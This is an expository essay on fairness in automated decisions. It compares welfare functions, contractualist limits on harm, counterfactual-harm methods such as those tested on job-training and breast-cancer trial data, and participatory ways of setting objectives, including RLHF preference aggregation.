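Suppose two students want one place, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the school tosses a coin. *Ex ante*, before the toss, each student has an expected utility of 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5. *Ex post*, after the toss, one student has 1 and the other has 0 however the coin lands, so the expected minimum is 0. If the school gave the place to its favourite, the minimum would be 0 on both views. A maximin planner, who maximises the minimum, therefore has a reason to toss the coin if they judge ex ante but not if they judge ex post. The two views would also disagree if the school could split the place into two half-courses worth 0.4 each. The coin toss has the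 higher minimum ex ante (0.5 against 0.4), but the half-courses have the higher minimum ex post (0.4 against 0). A planner who maximises the sum of utilities would reach the same decision on either view, because the expected sum equals the sum of the expected utilities.

The order of averaging and applying the welfare function matters in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Let $R$ be the list of total rewards that the affected people receive and $\phi$ the welfare function. Engineers can maximise the welfare of the expected rewards, $\phi(\mathbb{E}[R])$, or the expected welfare, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(R)]$. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the welfare of expected rewards guarantees fair treatment. That is right if fairness means equal prospects. Someone who cares how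 people actually end up would choose expected welfare instead, because a system trained to maximise $\phi(\mathbb{E}[R])$ could toss the coin and score 0.5 even though every toss leaves one student with nothing. For maximin, the generalised Gini function and the alpha-fair family, $\phi(\mathbb{E}[R])$ is at least as high as $\mathbb{E}[\phi(R)]$, so a developer who uses one of these and reports only the ex ante figure, $\phi(\mathbb{E}[R])$, is reporting the more flattering of the two.

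This matters less when people get many chances. A taxi driver who gets poor fares today may get good ones tomorrow, and over a year luck largely evens out. A student sits the exit exam only once or twice, so luck has little chance to even out.

Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the choice of welfare function does not matter in some cases. They study platforms that coordinate many participants, with taxi dispatch in New York as one application, and apply the welfare function to the participants' expected rewards. If the participants are interchangeable and the policy treats them all alike, maximising maximin, the generalised Gini function or any of a broad class of others is equivalent to maximising the average expected reward. Such a policy gives every driver the same expected earnings, and when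 everyone's expected reward is equal, these functions return that same amount. The choice of function matters again when people differ in ways that affect what they get, as patients and borrowers do, or when a planner judges by actual rather than expected results.

### Learning a policy from an experiment

Real planners don't have a table of everyone's utilities under each policy, since they see only one potential outcome per person. *Empirical welfare maximisation*, a method that Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) developed in *Who Should Be Treated?*, gets around this by estimating averages for whole policies. It works in four steps:

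1. Run an experiment that offers a programme at random, so that the chance $e$ of an offer is known.
2. List the policies worth considering, such as "offer training to everyone whose education and past earnings put them on one side of a straight line".
3. For each policy, find the people whom the experiment happened to treat as the policy would have, and average their outcomes, giving more weight to people whose treatment was less likely.
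4. Choose the policy with the highest average.

In symbols, with $A_i=1$ if person $i$ got an offer and $Y_i$ for the outcome, the estimate for policy $\pi$ is

$$\widehat W(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i\left[\frac{A_i\,\pi(X_i)}{e}+\frac{(1-A_i)(1-\pi(X_i))}{1-e}\right]$$

If two thirds of people get an offer, each person with one gets a weight of 1.5 and each person without one gets 3, which makes up for the uneven split. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that the expected shortfall from the best policy on the list shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size, so four times as much data halves the guaranteed limit on the shortfall. No method can achieve a faster rate across all the cases they consider.

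*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) reanalysed data from the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, a US experiment that offered job training at random. It used 9,223 applicants and their earnings over the following 30 months. Average earnings are an estimated $15,241 if nobody gets an offer, $16,520 if everyone does, and $16,673 under the best straight-line policy for choosing who does. Offering training to everyone achieves $1,279 of the $1,432 gain, and choosing who gets an offer adds only $153. Each estimated average has a standard error of more than $200. *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2025) reanalysed the same experiment with a more flexible method and also found the welfare gain uncertain, with a wide confidence interval.

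The method here maximises average earnings. Treating this as a measure of welfare assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody, which is the utilitarian sum with money as a proxy. Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, point out that a planner can drop this assumption without changing the method, by replacing each person's earnings $Y_i$ with a utility $U(Y_i)$ that rises more slowly at high incomes. An alpha-fair planner can do this. Welfare functions that depend on rank, such as the generalised Gini, need new methods, because how much one person's outcome counts depends on how the policy affects everyone else.

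Kitagawa and Tetenov later built such a method in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (2021). They argue that a policy with the highest total income may be undesirable if it increases inequality and the government can't redistribute income afterwards. Maximising total income first and relying on taxation to help the losers makes sense if the government can and will tax the winners, but otherwise the system's choice determines the final distribution.

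### Aiming at the worst-off share

Fan and colleagues propose a compromise between the average and the minimum, which is to maximise the average outcome of the worst-off share $\alpha$ of the population. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the $a$ of the alpha-fair family.) They call it *α-expected welfare*:

$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F_\pi^{-1}(t)\,dt$$

Here $F_\pi^{-1}(t)$ is the outcome of the person a fraction $t$ of the way through a ranking from worst-off to best-off under policy $\pi$. The formula gives the ordinary average when $\alpha=1$ and approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ approaches 0. For Eva, Femi and Gus, B is better when $\alpha$ is below two thirds and A is better above it.

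In a large population, $W_\alpha$ answers the objection that maximin lets one person decide everything. It also protects a planner who takes a policy from one city to another, because it is the lowest average outcome in any subgroup that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the original population. However, transfers within the worst-off share don't change the score. With $\alpha$ at two thirds, changing B from 6, 6 and 4 to 6, 5 and 5 leaves the score at 5, although it helps the poorest person at the expense of someone better off.

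On the job-training data, Fan and colleagues compared straight-line policies aimed at different shares:

| Policy | Average earnings of the lowest-earning quarter | Average earnings of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Offer training to nobody | $377 | $15,241 |
| Offer training to everyone | $451 | $16,520 |
| Best for the overall average | $453 | $16,673 |
| Best for the lowest 30% | $525 | $16,093 |
| Best for the lowest 25% | $531 | $15,773 |

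A planner who maximises the overall average leaves the lowest quarter of people with 14.6% less than they could have had, while maximising for the lowest quarter puts the overall average only 5.4% below its maximum. Fan and colleagues conclude that policymakers who want more equality should maximise for a small share of people at the bottom, such as the lowest 25% or 30%.

This trade looks better in percentages than in dollars. People in the lowest quarter gain $78 each, while the average person loses $900. For every 100 applicants, 25 people gain a total of $1,950 and the other 75 lose about $92,000. To break even, a planner would have to value a dollar to the lowest quarter about 47 times as much as a dollar to everyone else. Aiming at the lowest 30% reduces the average loss to $580 and still gives the lowest quarter $72 each, but the ratio is still about 33 to 1.

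The loss is so large because the policy for the lowest quarter offers training to only 35% of applicants. Places aren't scarce in this exercise, so turning people away doesn't free up a place for anyone poorer. Fan and colleagues show that when a planner can use any rule, the best one offers training if it reduces a person's expected shortfall from a certain earnings cutoff, and ignores any gain above that cutoff. Some people whom training would help on average can therefore be turned away because it slightly raises their risk of very low earnings. They acknowledge that raising earnings at the bottom may lower them for the better-off. They suggest, but don't test, a constraint that would keep the whole distribution of earnings at least as good as it would be without the programme.

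The estimates for the lowest quarter are also uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for the $531 runs from $439 to $622, but it assumes there is a single best policy. An interval without that assumption runs from $146 to $915, which includes the $377 that the lowest quarter would average with no programme.

*Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) analyzed the same experiment but found that the best policy for a cautious planner, who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, was essentially the same as the best policy for a planner who looks only at the average. The two studies differ in several ways, including how they measure caution and whether they look at people who enrolled in training (the 2026 paper) or people who were offered it (Fan and colleagues). The 2026 paper also measures earnings on a logarithmic scale, on which a dollar to someone earning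 $500 already counts 40 times as much as a dollar to someone earning $20,000, so extra caution may make little difference to the best policy.

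## The case for limiting harm to each person

If the school in the first section gives all four students a place, Ben gains a diploma and Dev loses one, so the number of passes is the same as without the programme. Every welfare function in the last section except the weighted sum gives the two situations the same score, because the formulas depend only on the list of utilities, not on who has which. People who want to limit harm to each person think the swap matters. Dev can ask what justifies making him worse off, and it doesn't seem enough to tell him that Ben gained as much as he lost.

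### Justifying a policy to each person

*Contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, starts from this demand for a justification. On his view, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that to apply this test, we compare objections one at a time. A person's objection to a principle fails if every alternative would put a heavier burden on someone else. People may object only on their own behalf, so many people's small complaints can't add up to outweigh one person's large complaint.

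Politika retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who has had an accident in a transmitter room during a World Cup match that millions are watching. Suppose rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast. A planner who adds up utilities will leave Jones in pain if the audience is large enough. A contractualist compares his pain with what any single viewer would lose, and interrupts the broadcast.

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives a reason for setting limits in advance instead of weighing each case as it comes. People want assurance that certain things won't happen to them, and they can have it only if others accept general principles. Derek Parfit had argued that contractualism would require one man, Grey, to give up an organ whenever another, White, would gain many more years from it than Grey would lose. Scanlon replies that under such a principle White couldn't count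 on keeping the organ either, because a third person might need it more. The same reasoning seems to apply to a hospital or a bank. If patients could lose a treatment whenever a model identified someone who would benefit more, they couldn't plan on having it.

Scanlon also says that his formulation has some serious problems, and critics attack its ban on adding up complaints more than any other part. Suppose five swimmers are stranded on one rock and one swimmer on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide comes in. All six have the same objection to being left, which suggests that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Contractualists answer that the lone swimmer's claim cancels one of the five, and the remaining four break the tie in favor of saving the five.

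Parfit's other cases are harder to answer. In one, everybody will die at 30 unless a planner acts. The planner can give a woman called Blue 40 more years, or give Blue and as many as a million others 5 more years each. Comparing complaints one by one favours giving Blue the 40 years, a conclusion Parfit thought clearly false. He concluded that people's claims should be stronger the worse off they are, which brings back the priority for the worst-off from the last section. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) quotes Scanlon as writing in 2002 that he had been "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation".

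These cases count heavily against a complete ban on adding up losses across people, but less against a limit on grave harm. Five years of life is a serious loss, so it is plausible that a million such losses outweigh one loss of 40 years. It is less plausible that many people each missing a few minutes of football could outweigh a grave harm to one person.

### Policies that are certain to harm someone

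A second objection is that almost any large policy harms somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who lives in a city full of cars, benefits from them all his life, and dies when a careful driver hits him. His loss is greater than the inconvenience that a ban on driving would cause any one person, so contractualism seems to require the ban. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that prohibitions of this kind, extended to everyday risks, "would rule out all action". She concludes that only principles that give weight to the number of people affected can regulate such risks. A decision system that handles a million cases faces the same problem, since some of its decisions will certainly go wrong.

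The most common contractualist answer is to judge a policy ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will lose. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends this answer. For example, a hospital's new triage model might cut every patient's risk of death from 3% to 2% but also cause the deaths of a few patients whom the old rules would have saved. On this view, the hospital can justify the model to each patient separately, because each has a better chance of survival with it. The number of deaths matters only through its effect on each person's own risk, so the hospital doesn't need to add up harms across patients.

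*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the dilemma this creates. If contractualists allow objections based on actual outcomes, they can hardly justify any public policy. If they allow only objections based on prospects, their theory may recommend the same things as cost-benefit analysis. But prospect-based contractualism and cost-benefit analysis differ when people's prospects differ. If the triage model lowered the average risk but raised it from 3% to 4% for patients with a rare disease, those patients could object before anyone had died. A hospital can test for such an increase because it is an average effect in a subgroup.

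The ex ante answer has trouble when people know different amounts about their fate. Suppose 100 workers are in a field with one hidden mine, and Zoe could disarm it but would certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. If she doesn't, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each worker has only a 1% chance of being injured, so judged by prospects, Zoe has the strongest complaint and may refuse, even though someone is then certain to suffer the worse harm.

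Frances Kamm's ambulance cases show how identifying the victim changes people's judgement. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. Far fewer would say the driver must not brake for a pedestrian in front of the ambulance, even if the delay would kill the five patients inside. A predictive model makes decisions more like the second case because it helps identify who is likely to be harmed. As a hospital learns more about each patient, it can truthfully tell fewer of them that they had the same chance as everyone else.

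Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. Compensation is another reason to count actual harms. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a purely ex ante theory can't explain why society owes anything to the people a justified risk injures.

### How many people a policy harms

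The philosophers' examples stipulate who would lose and how much, but an institution has to estimate this. The *fraction negatively affected* is the share of people who suffer counterfactual harm, meaning that they end up worse off than they would have been under the alternative. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, stress that this differs from an average effect, even within a narrow subgroup, because it depends on what would happen to the same person under both options, whereas an average effect compares two groups of people.

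Not even a perfect randomised trial reveals that fraction. Suppose a trial shows that 50% of people succeed without a treatment and 70% succeed with it. Let $h$ be the number in every 100 who would succeed without the treatment but fail with it. Everyone then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Would succeed with it | Would fail with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed without it | $50-h$ | $h$ | 50 |
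| Would fail without it | $20+h$ | $30-h$ | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The trial establishes the totals but says nothing about $h$. No cell can be negative, so $h$ can be anything from 0 to 30. Among a million people, the net gain of 200,000 successes might mean that the treatment helped 200,000 and harmed nobody. It might equally mean that it helped 500,000 and harmed 300,000. A larger trial would estimate the totals more precisely but would leave this range as wide as before. In general, if success goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$,

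$$\max(0,\;p_0-p_1)\;\le\;\text{fraction negatively affected}\;\le\;\min(p_0,\;1-p_1)$$

Information about people can narrow the range. Suppose the million people consist of two equal groups, and success rises from 10% to 40% in one and from 90% to 100% in the other. Overall, success still rises from 50% to 70%. The treatment harms nobody in the second group, since everyone in it succeeds, and at most 10% of the first, since only 10% would have succeeded without it. The upper limit on the number harmed falls from 300,000 to 50,000. The information can also show that some people were harmed. If success instead rose from 10% to 60% in the first group and fell from 90% to 80% in the second, the treatment must have harmed at least 50,000 people.

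Researchers can also narrow the range by assuming that people who would do well without the treatment are at least as likely as others to do well with it. The share harmed in the original trial then can't exceed 50% × 30%, or 15%. This assumption is often plausible in medicine, because healthier patients tend to do better whatever their doctors give them. But Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, point out that no experiment can test it, because it concerns each person's outcomes with and without the treatment, and only one of those ever happens.

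Yan and colleagues also separate the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does through an intermediate effect, such as a cancer drug's toxicity. The direct and indirect effects can cancel out. In their example, the drug's direct effect harms half the population and its indirect effect harms the other half, yet nobody ends up worse off overall. A hospital that looked only at final outcomes would miss the chance to make the drug less toxic.

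### Putting a harm limit into the objective

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, offered an early formula for including harm in what an AI system maximises. They describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either, so a system that compares only survival rates would rank them equally. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while the first harms none. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour the first treatment.

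Their *harm-penalised utility* is

$$V=U-\lambda h$$

where $U$ is the person's utility, $h$ is the expected loss compared with a default action, such as giving no treatment, and $\lambda$ is the extra weight on harm. An action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the change it makes to expected utility, so a system with $\lambda=0$ will accept any amount of harm for an equal benefit. With $\lambda=1$ it requires twice as much benefit as harm.

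Limiting harm is different from avoiding risk. Suppose Alice has put $80 into an investment that returns $100 on average but varies widely, and asks an AI assistant to manage it. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies her stake by 20, the most it can, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalises variation may shrink or cancel the investment, and never chooses a trade that would add $10 to her return for certain. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces her expected return, because it distinguishes losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

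Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. Choosing a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%. That is a very good trade if the model is right. However, the model relies on assumptions about how the same patient would fare at different doses, and the trials behind it can't confirm them.

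Richens and colleagues prove that engineers can't always get the same result without counterfactuals by giving a low score to whichever treatment they know to be harmful. For any objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the system choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. The proof assumes that the user cares enough about outcomes and that the system has at least two alternatives to the default. The theorem doesn't show how common such changes are, and it matters only to people who accept this definition of harm.

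*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) describes a related approach by Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang. A doctor can make a fatal mistake by giving a treatment that kills the patient or by withholding one that would have saved them. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the first mistake as worse, which is how they interpret "first, do no harm". Because trials don't reveal how many patients of each kind there are, they choose the treatment with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a treatment's result and the best available result.

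Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, replace the weight with a cap. Earlier researchers had worked out such caps for a choice between two treatments. Scauda and colleagues allow any number, and start from whatever treatments people are already getting. In simplified notation, with $Z$ for a person's current treatment, $Z'$ for the new one and $Y$ for the outcome, the problem is to

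$$\text{maximise }\;\mathbb{E}[Y(Z')]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sup_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\max\{Y(Z)-Y(Z'),\,0\}\big]\le B$$

The expression in square brackets is a person's loss from the change, or zero if the person gains. The symbol $\gamma$ stands for any pattern of potential outcomes that fits the trial data, and $\sup$ gives the expected harm under the worst of these patterns. The planner therefore gets the highest average outcome that keeps expected harm below $B$ even in the worst case.

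The solution is to rank groups by their average gain divided by their worst-case harm, and to move people to better treatments in that order until the cap is reached. Here are two groups from an example in the paper:

| Group | Success now | Success with the best treatment | Gain | Worst-case share harmed | Gain ÷ harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| Second | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8.0 |

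A planner who looks only at gains would start with the first group. Suppose the groups are equal in size, everyone starts on the worse treatment, and the cap is 5% of the whole population. Moving the second group first uses half the cap and leaves enough to move a third of the first group, which raises overall success by 28.3 points. Starting with the first group would use up the cap after two thirds of that group and raise overall success by only 16.7 points. Without a cap, the planner would move everyone and gain 45 points.

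When outcomes are either success or failure, the best plan can also skip intermediate treatments, so that anyone who moves goes straight to the best treatment for their group. Scauda and colleagues call this "leapfrogging" and prove that it holds for other outcomes under certain conditions.

They tried the method on I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial, using records of 987 patients across 10 treatment arms, including a standard control arm. The outcome was whether any invasive cancer remained after treatment. They divided patients by cancer subtype and ranked the combinations of subtype and treatment by how urgently patients should switch to a better treatment. For example, among patients with triple-negative cancer, 19% responded fully on the control arm and 66% on pembrolizumab. Switching them from control to pembrolizumab would therefore raise the response rate by 47 percentage points and harm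 at most the 19% who would have responded on the control arm.

The rankings by worst-case harm and by average gain had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 means identical order. The correlation rose to 0.83 when the researchers assumed that patients who do well on one treatment tend to do well on another. Ranking by average gain put one combination in the top tier, triple-negative patients on the control arm, while ranking by worst-case harm put three there, all on the control arm.

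These results show that counting harm can change a planner's priorities, but they don't show which priorities are right for breast cancer. In simulations with samples as small as the real ones, the method found only about half of the true top three or top six combinations. Scauda and colleagues warn against using the results as clinical advice, partly because the trial adjusted its assignments as it ran, so the raw response rates may be misleading.

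The cap also protects individuals less than the moral argument seems to demand. Scauda and colleagues acknowledge that the cap limits total expected harm but doesn't guarantee the safety of any person or subgroup. It adds up losses across people, and contractualists object when planners add up gains in the same way. A planner could try to protect everyone by setting $B$ to zero, but this would block the treatment that raised success from 50% to 70%, because the trial can't rule out that it harms 30% of people, even though it might harm nobody.

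The amount of harm counted also depends on the baseline. If the treatment with 70% success were already standard, going back to the one with 50% would harm at least 20% of people and perhaps as many as 50%. A cap on harm therefore favours whatever an institution already does. If a bank's current system wrongly refuses someone and the new system would too, that person doesn't count as harmed.

### Whether harm should count for more than benefit

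Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl devised an example that researchers on both sides have debated at length. A treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It saves 28 of every 100 women and harms none, but of every 100 men it saves 49 and kills 21 who would have lived without it. The example is unusual because additional data from outside the trial determine these numbers exactly. Should doctors give the treatment to men?

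Scauda and colleagues think it uncontroversial that women should come first if there isn't enough of the treatment for everyone. Withholding it from men when there is plenty is much harder to defend. A doctor who counts a death from the treatment as more than 2.33 (49/21) times as bad as a death from the disease will withhold it, and 28 more men in every 100 will die. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that, in general, "more people will die" if policymakers weigh harm more heavily than benefit and the outcome is death.

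Defenders of the heavier weight reply that the treatment kills the 21 men, while the disease would kill the 49, and many people think killing is worse than failing to save. That position is coherent, but ex ante contractualism doesn't support it here. If nothing distinguishes one man from another beforehand, a doctor can truthfully tell each man that the treatment improves his chance of survival by 28 percentage points. Only someone who judges by actual outcomes has a reason to protect the 21 at the expense of the 49.

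Sarvet and Stensrud, who say they don't promote either approach, also point out that patients can't know, even after the event, which kind of patient they were, so nobody can check directly whether a policy achieved its aim. They contrast counterfactual harm with *interventionist harm*, which occurs when a treatment gives a patient a lower expected utility than no treatment, given everything relevant that the doctor knows. Researchers can measure interventionist harm in a trial. The concept also fits medical practice, in which doctors may choose either of two treatments with equally good average results, even though some patients would have done better on the other.

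The defenders can answer that people care about many things they can't observe, and that a range is still informative. A hospital that knows a treatment may harm up to 30% of patients has a reason to find out who they are, and in the example of the men, it could. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that when data from outside a trial raise the minimum possible share of people harmed, those data also show that the treatment helps, on average, either the people who would choose it or the people who wouldn't, and harms the other group. This assumes that the people in the trial resemble those outside it. A doctor who asked each man what he would choose could then treat only the group that benefits on average, which would save more lives than treating all the men. Both sides would welcome that result, but they still disagree about cases where no such information exists.

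### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud found a different problem, which arises when there are more than two options. They invented three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet made the patient ill, and ranked the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
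| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off and the rest worse off. Between 1/2 and 2/3 also do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and the rest do worse. A hospital that switches whenever a change helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment does, so the hospital would then have to go back to no treatment.

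The circle arises because the rule counts how many people gain or lose and ignores how much, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Expected utility can't produce a circle, because each treatment gets a single number. However, someone has to choose the utilities, and that choice can reverse the result. With one set that Sawant and Stensrud try, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. Another set, which keeps the six outcomes in the same order, gives exactly the opposite ranking of treatments.

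Supporters of harm limits can point out that Sawant and Stensrud themselves say they built the example to produce a circle. Sawant and Stensrud also say that the problem doesn't occur when there are only two possible outcomes and harm and benefit count equally. Richens et al. and Scauda et al. measure the size of each loss as well as the number of people who lose. They also compare every option with the same baseline, so each option gets a single figure for harm, and ranking options by that figure can't produce a circle.

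That last answer works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the hospital measures harm against what it did the year before, it can adopt strong antibiotics one year and weak ones the next, with each change helping at least as many patients as it harms. After both changes, at least two thirds of its patients will be worse off than if it had done nothing. A company that replaces its model every few months could make the same mistake unless it also compares each new version with the system it started from.

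## The case for letting affected people set the objective

Every formula in the last two sections contains a number that somebody has to choose, such as a welfare weight, a cap on harm or the baseline for measuring it. People who hold the fourth view think the choice is political because it settles whose interests count and by how much. They conclude that the people affected by the decisions should make this choice. Kasy treats the welfare weights that an institution's policies imply as a measure of who has power, and by that measure a bank's refused applicants have none.

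Kasy makes two arguments for democratic control. The first is that pressure on companies has to come from outside management. Companies mostly maximise profit, so appeals to their engineers' ethics will change little unless the change is also profitable. But workers can strike, journalists and consumers can shame or boycott a company, and governments can tax it or take it to court. The second argument is that self-determination is valuable in itself, and people whose lives are so interdependent can't achieve it individually. Kasy therefore wants binding collective decisions at many levels of society, especially by the people a system affects most.

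According to a review by the economist Autor (2026), Kasy argues in *The Means of Prediction* that people would gain little protection from owning their data. Models learn patterns across many people, so someone who withholds their own data barely changes what a company can predict, even about them.

Kasy also denies that the subject is too technical for voters. Different algorithms give roughly the same predictions for a given problem, so what matters is the objective, the data and the available options. As Autor puts it, people don't need to be automotive engineers to vote on who has the right of way at a crosswalk. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, objects that Kasy's book may understate the importance of explaining complex systems. The hospital programme supports this objection, since voters could easily have approved "predict future spending" without suspecting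 what it would do to Black patients.

Kasy's appeal to democracy covers more than elections, though Autor expects some readers to scoff at it given democracy's current state. Kasy's suggestions include *sortition*, in which randomly chosen citizens deliberate like a jury, and *liquid democracy*, in which people vote on each question or lend their vote to someone they trust, and can take it back at any time.

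### Turning judgements into an objective

Few people could write down their own welfare weights, but most can say which of two cases should come first. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns such answers into scores. It assumes that the probability of someone choosing $a$ over $b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}$$

A computer then finds the scores that make the recorded answers most likely. If there are only two options and 75% of people choose $a$, then $a$ scores about 1.1 higher than the other option.

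Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used this model to set priorities among transplant patients. A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney, and an algorithm looks for swaps between them. Several sets of swaps may produce the same number of transplants, and something has to break the tie. The researchers worked in four steps:

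1. They asked 100 people to name attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and attributes it ought not to. Age, health-related behaviour and general health came out on top.
2. They gave each attribute two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight patient profiles.
3. They showed another 289 people all 28 pairs of profiles and asked who should get a single kidney.
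4. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores and used them only to break ties, so the scores could never reduce the number of transplants.

Participants chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of the comparisons that included this profile. The figure was 56.1% for an otherwise identical 70-year-old. In simulations, the order of the profiles mattered but their exact scores hardly did. The scores significantly raised or lowered the chances of a match for patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types, depending on the patient's profile.

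A single set of scores hides disagreement. As *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes, the algorithm will always pick the higher-scoring profile. If 55% of people favoured one patient and 45% the other, the first would win every tie.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) kept people's views separate for longer. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers deliver donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each built a model of their own views on who should get a donation and how far volunteers should drive. For each new donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients. The *Borda rule* then combines the rankings, giving a recipient 0 points for last place and one more for each place higher. Staff see the resulting recommendations with an explanation.

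In tests on past donations, the system spread food more equitably than human dispatchers without losing efficiency. Participants trusted it and considered it fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that the project had a few dozen voters, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons. The models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy, so a person's model would vote against that person's own judgement about one time in ten.

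### When people care about each other's shares

These methods ask people to rank cases. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, also let people say how much inequality bothers them. Let $u_i$ be what person $i$ gets from their own share, $b_i$ how much they mind being behind others, and $a_i$ how much they mind being ahead. The system maximises the sum of

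$$v_i=u_i-b_i\cdot(\text{average shortfall behind others})-a_i\cdot(\text{average lead over others})$$

instead of the sum of $u_i$. For example, suppose a school has 10 hours of tutoring to divide between Hana, who gets 10 units of utility from each hour, and Ivo, who gets 9. The plain sum is highest, at 100, when Hana gets every hour. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are 0.1 for both of them, each unit of difference between the two costs the new objective 0.2. The best plan is now to give each about 47.4 units. The plain sum falls by 5.3, to 94.7, but the new objective rises from 80 to 94.7. If an hour were worth only 5 to Ivo, Hana would keep all of them, because equality would cost too much.

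Asking people about inequality is therefore most useful when they value the goods almost equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that the relative loss in the plain sum grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, however many people take part. The gain in the new objective can exceed this loss by any factor. However, a single person can lose a lot. Hana gives up more than half of her utility, and in a group of $n$ people someone may keep only about $1/n$ of theirs.

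The plan would also be the same if Hana didn't mind inequality at all and Ivo's $b_i$ were 0.2. Ivo therefore has a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that give nobody a reason to lie. Their main example is random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. This rule ignores everyone else's answers.

### Language models and the "mythical" user

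Developers of language models already use an objective that many people help set. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a reward for each response, and the developer trains the language model to earn a high reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) observe in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this method fits one set of utilities to people who have different ones. The fitted utilities describe a "mythical" user who may resemble nobody.

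When training doesn't limit how far the model can change, RLHF picks the same winner as the Borda rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people put blue first. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but it's defensible, because two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last.

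More seriously, comparisons may not show how much people care. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Suppose the 60% get a utility of 1 from a direct answer and 0.9 from one with caveats, while the 40% get 0 and 1 respectively. Average utility is 0.6 for direct answers and 0.94 for answers with caveats. If everybody reliably chooses what they prefer, direct answers win 60% of comparisons and the developer trains the model to give them, even though their average utility is lower.

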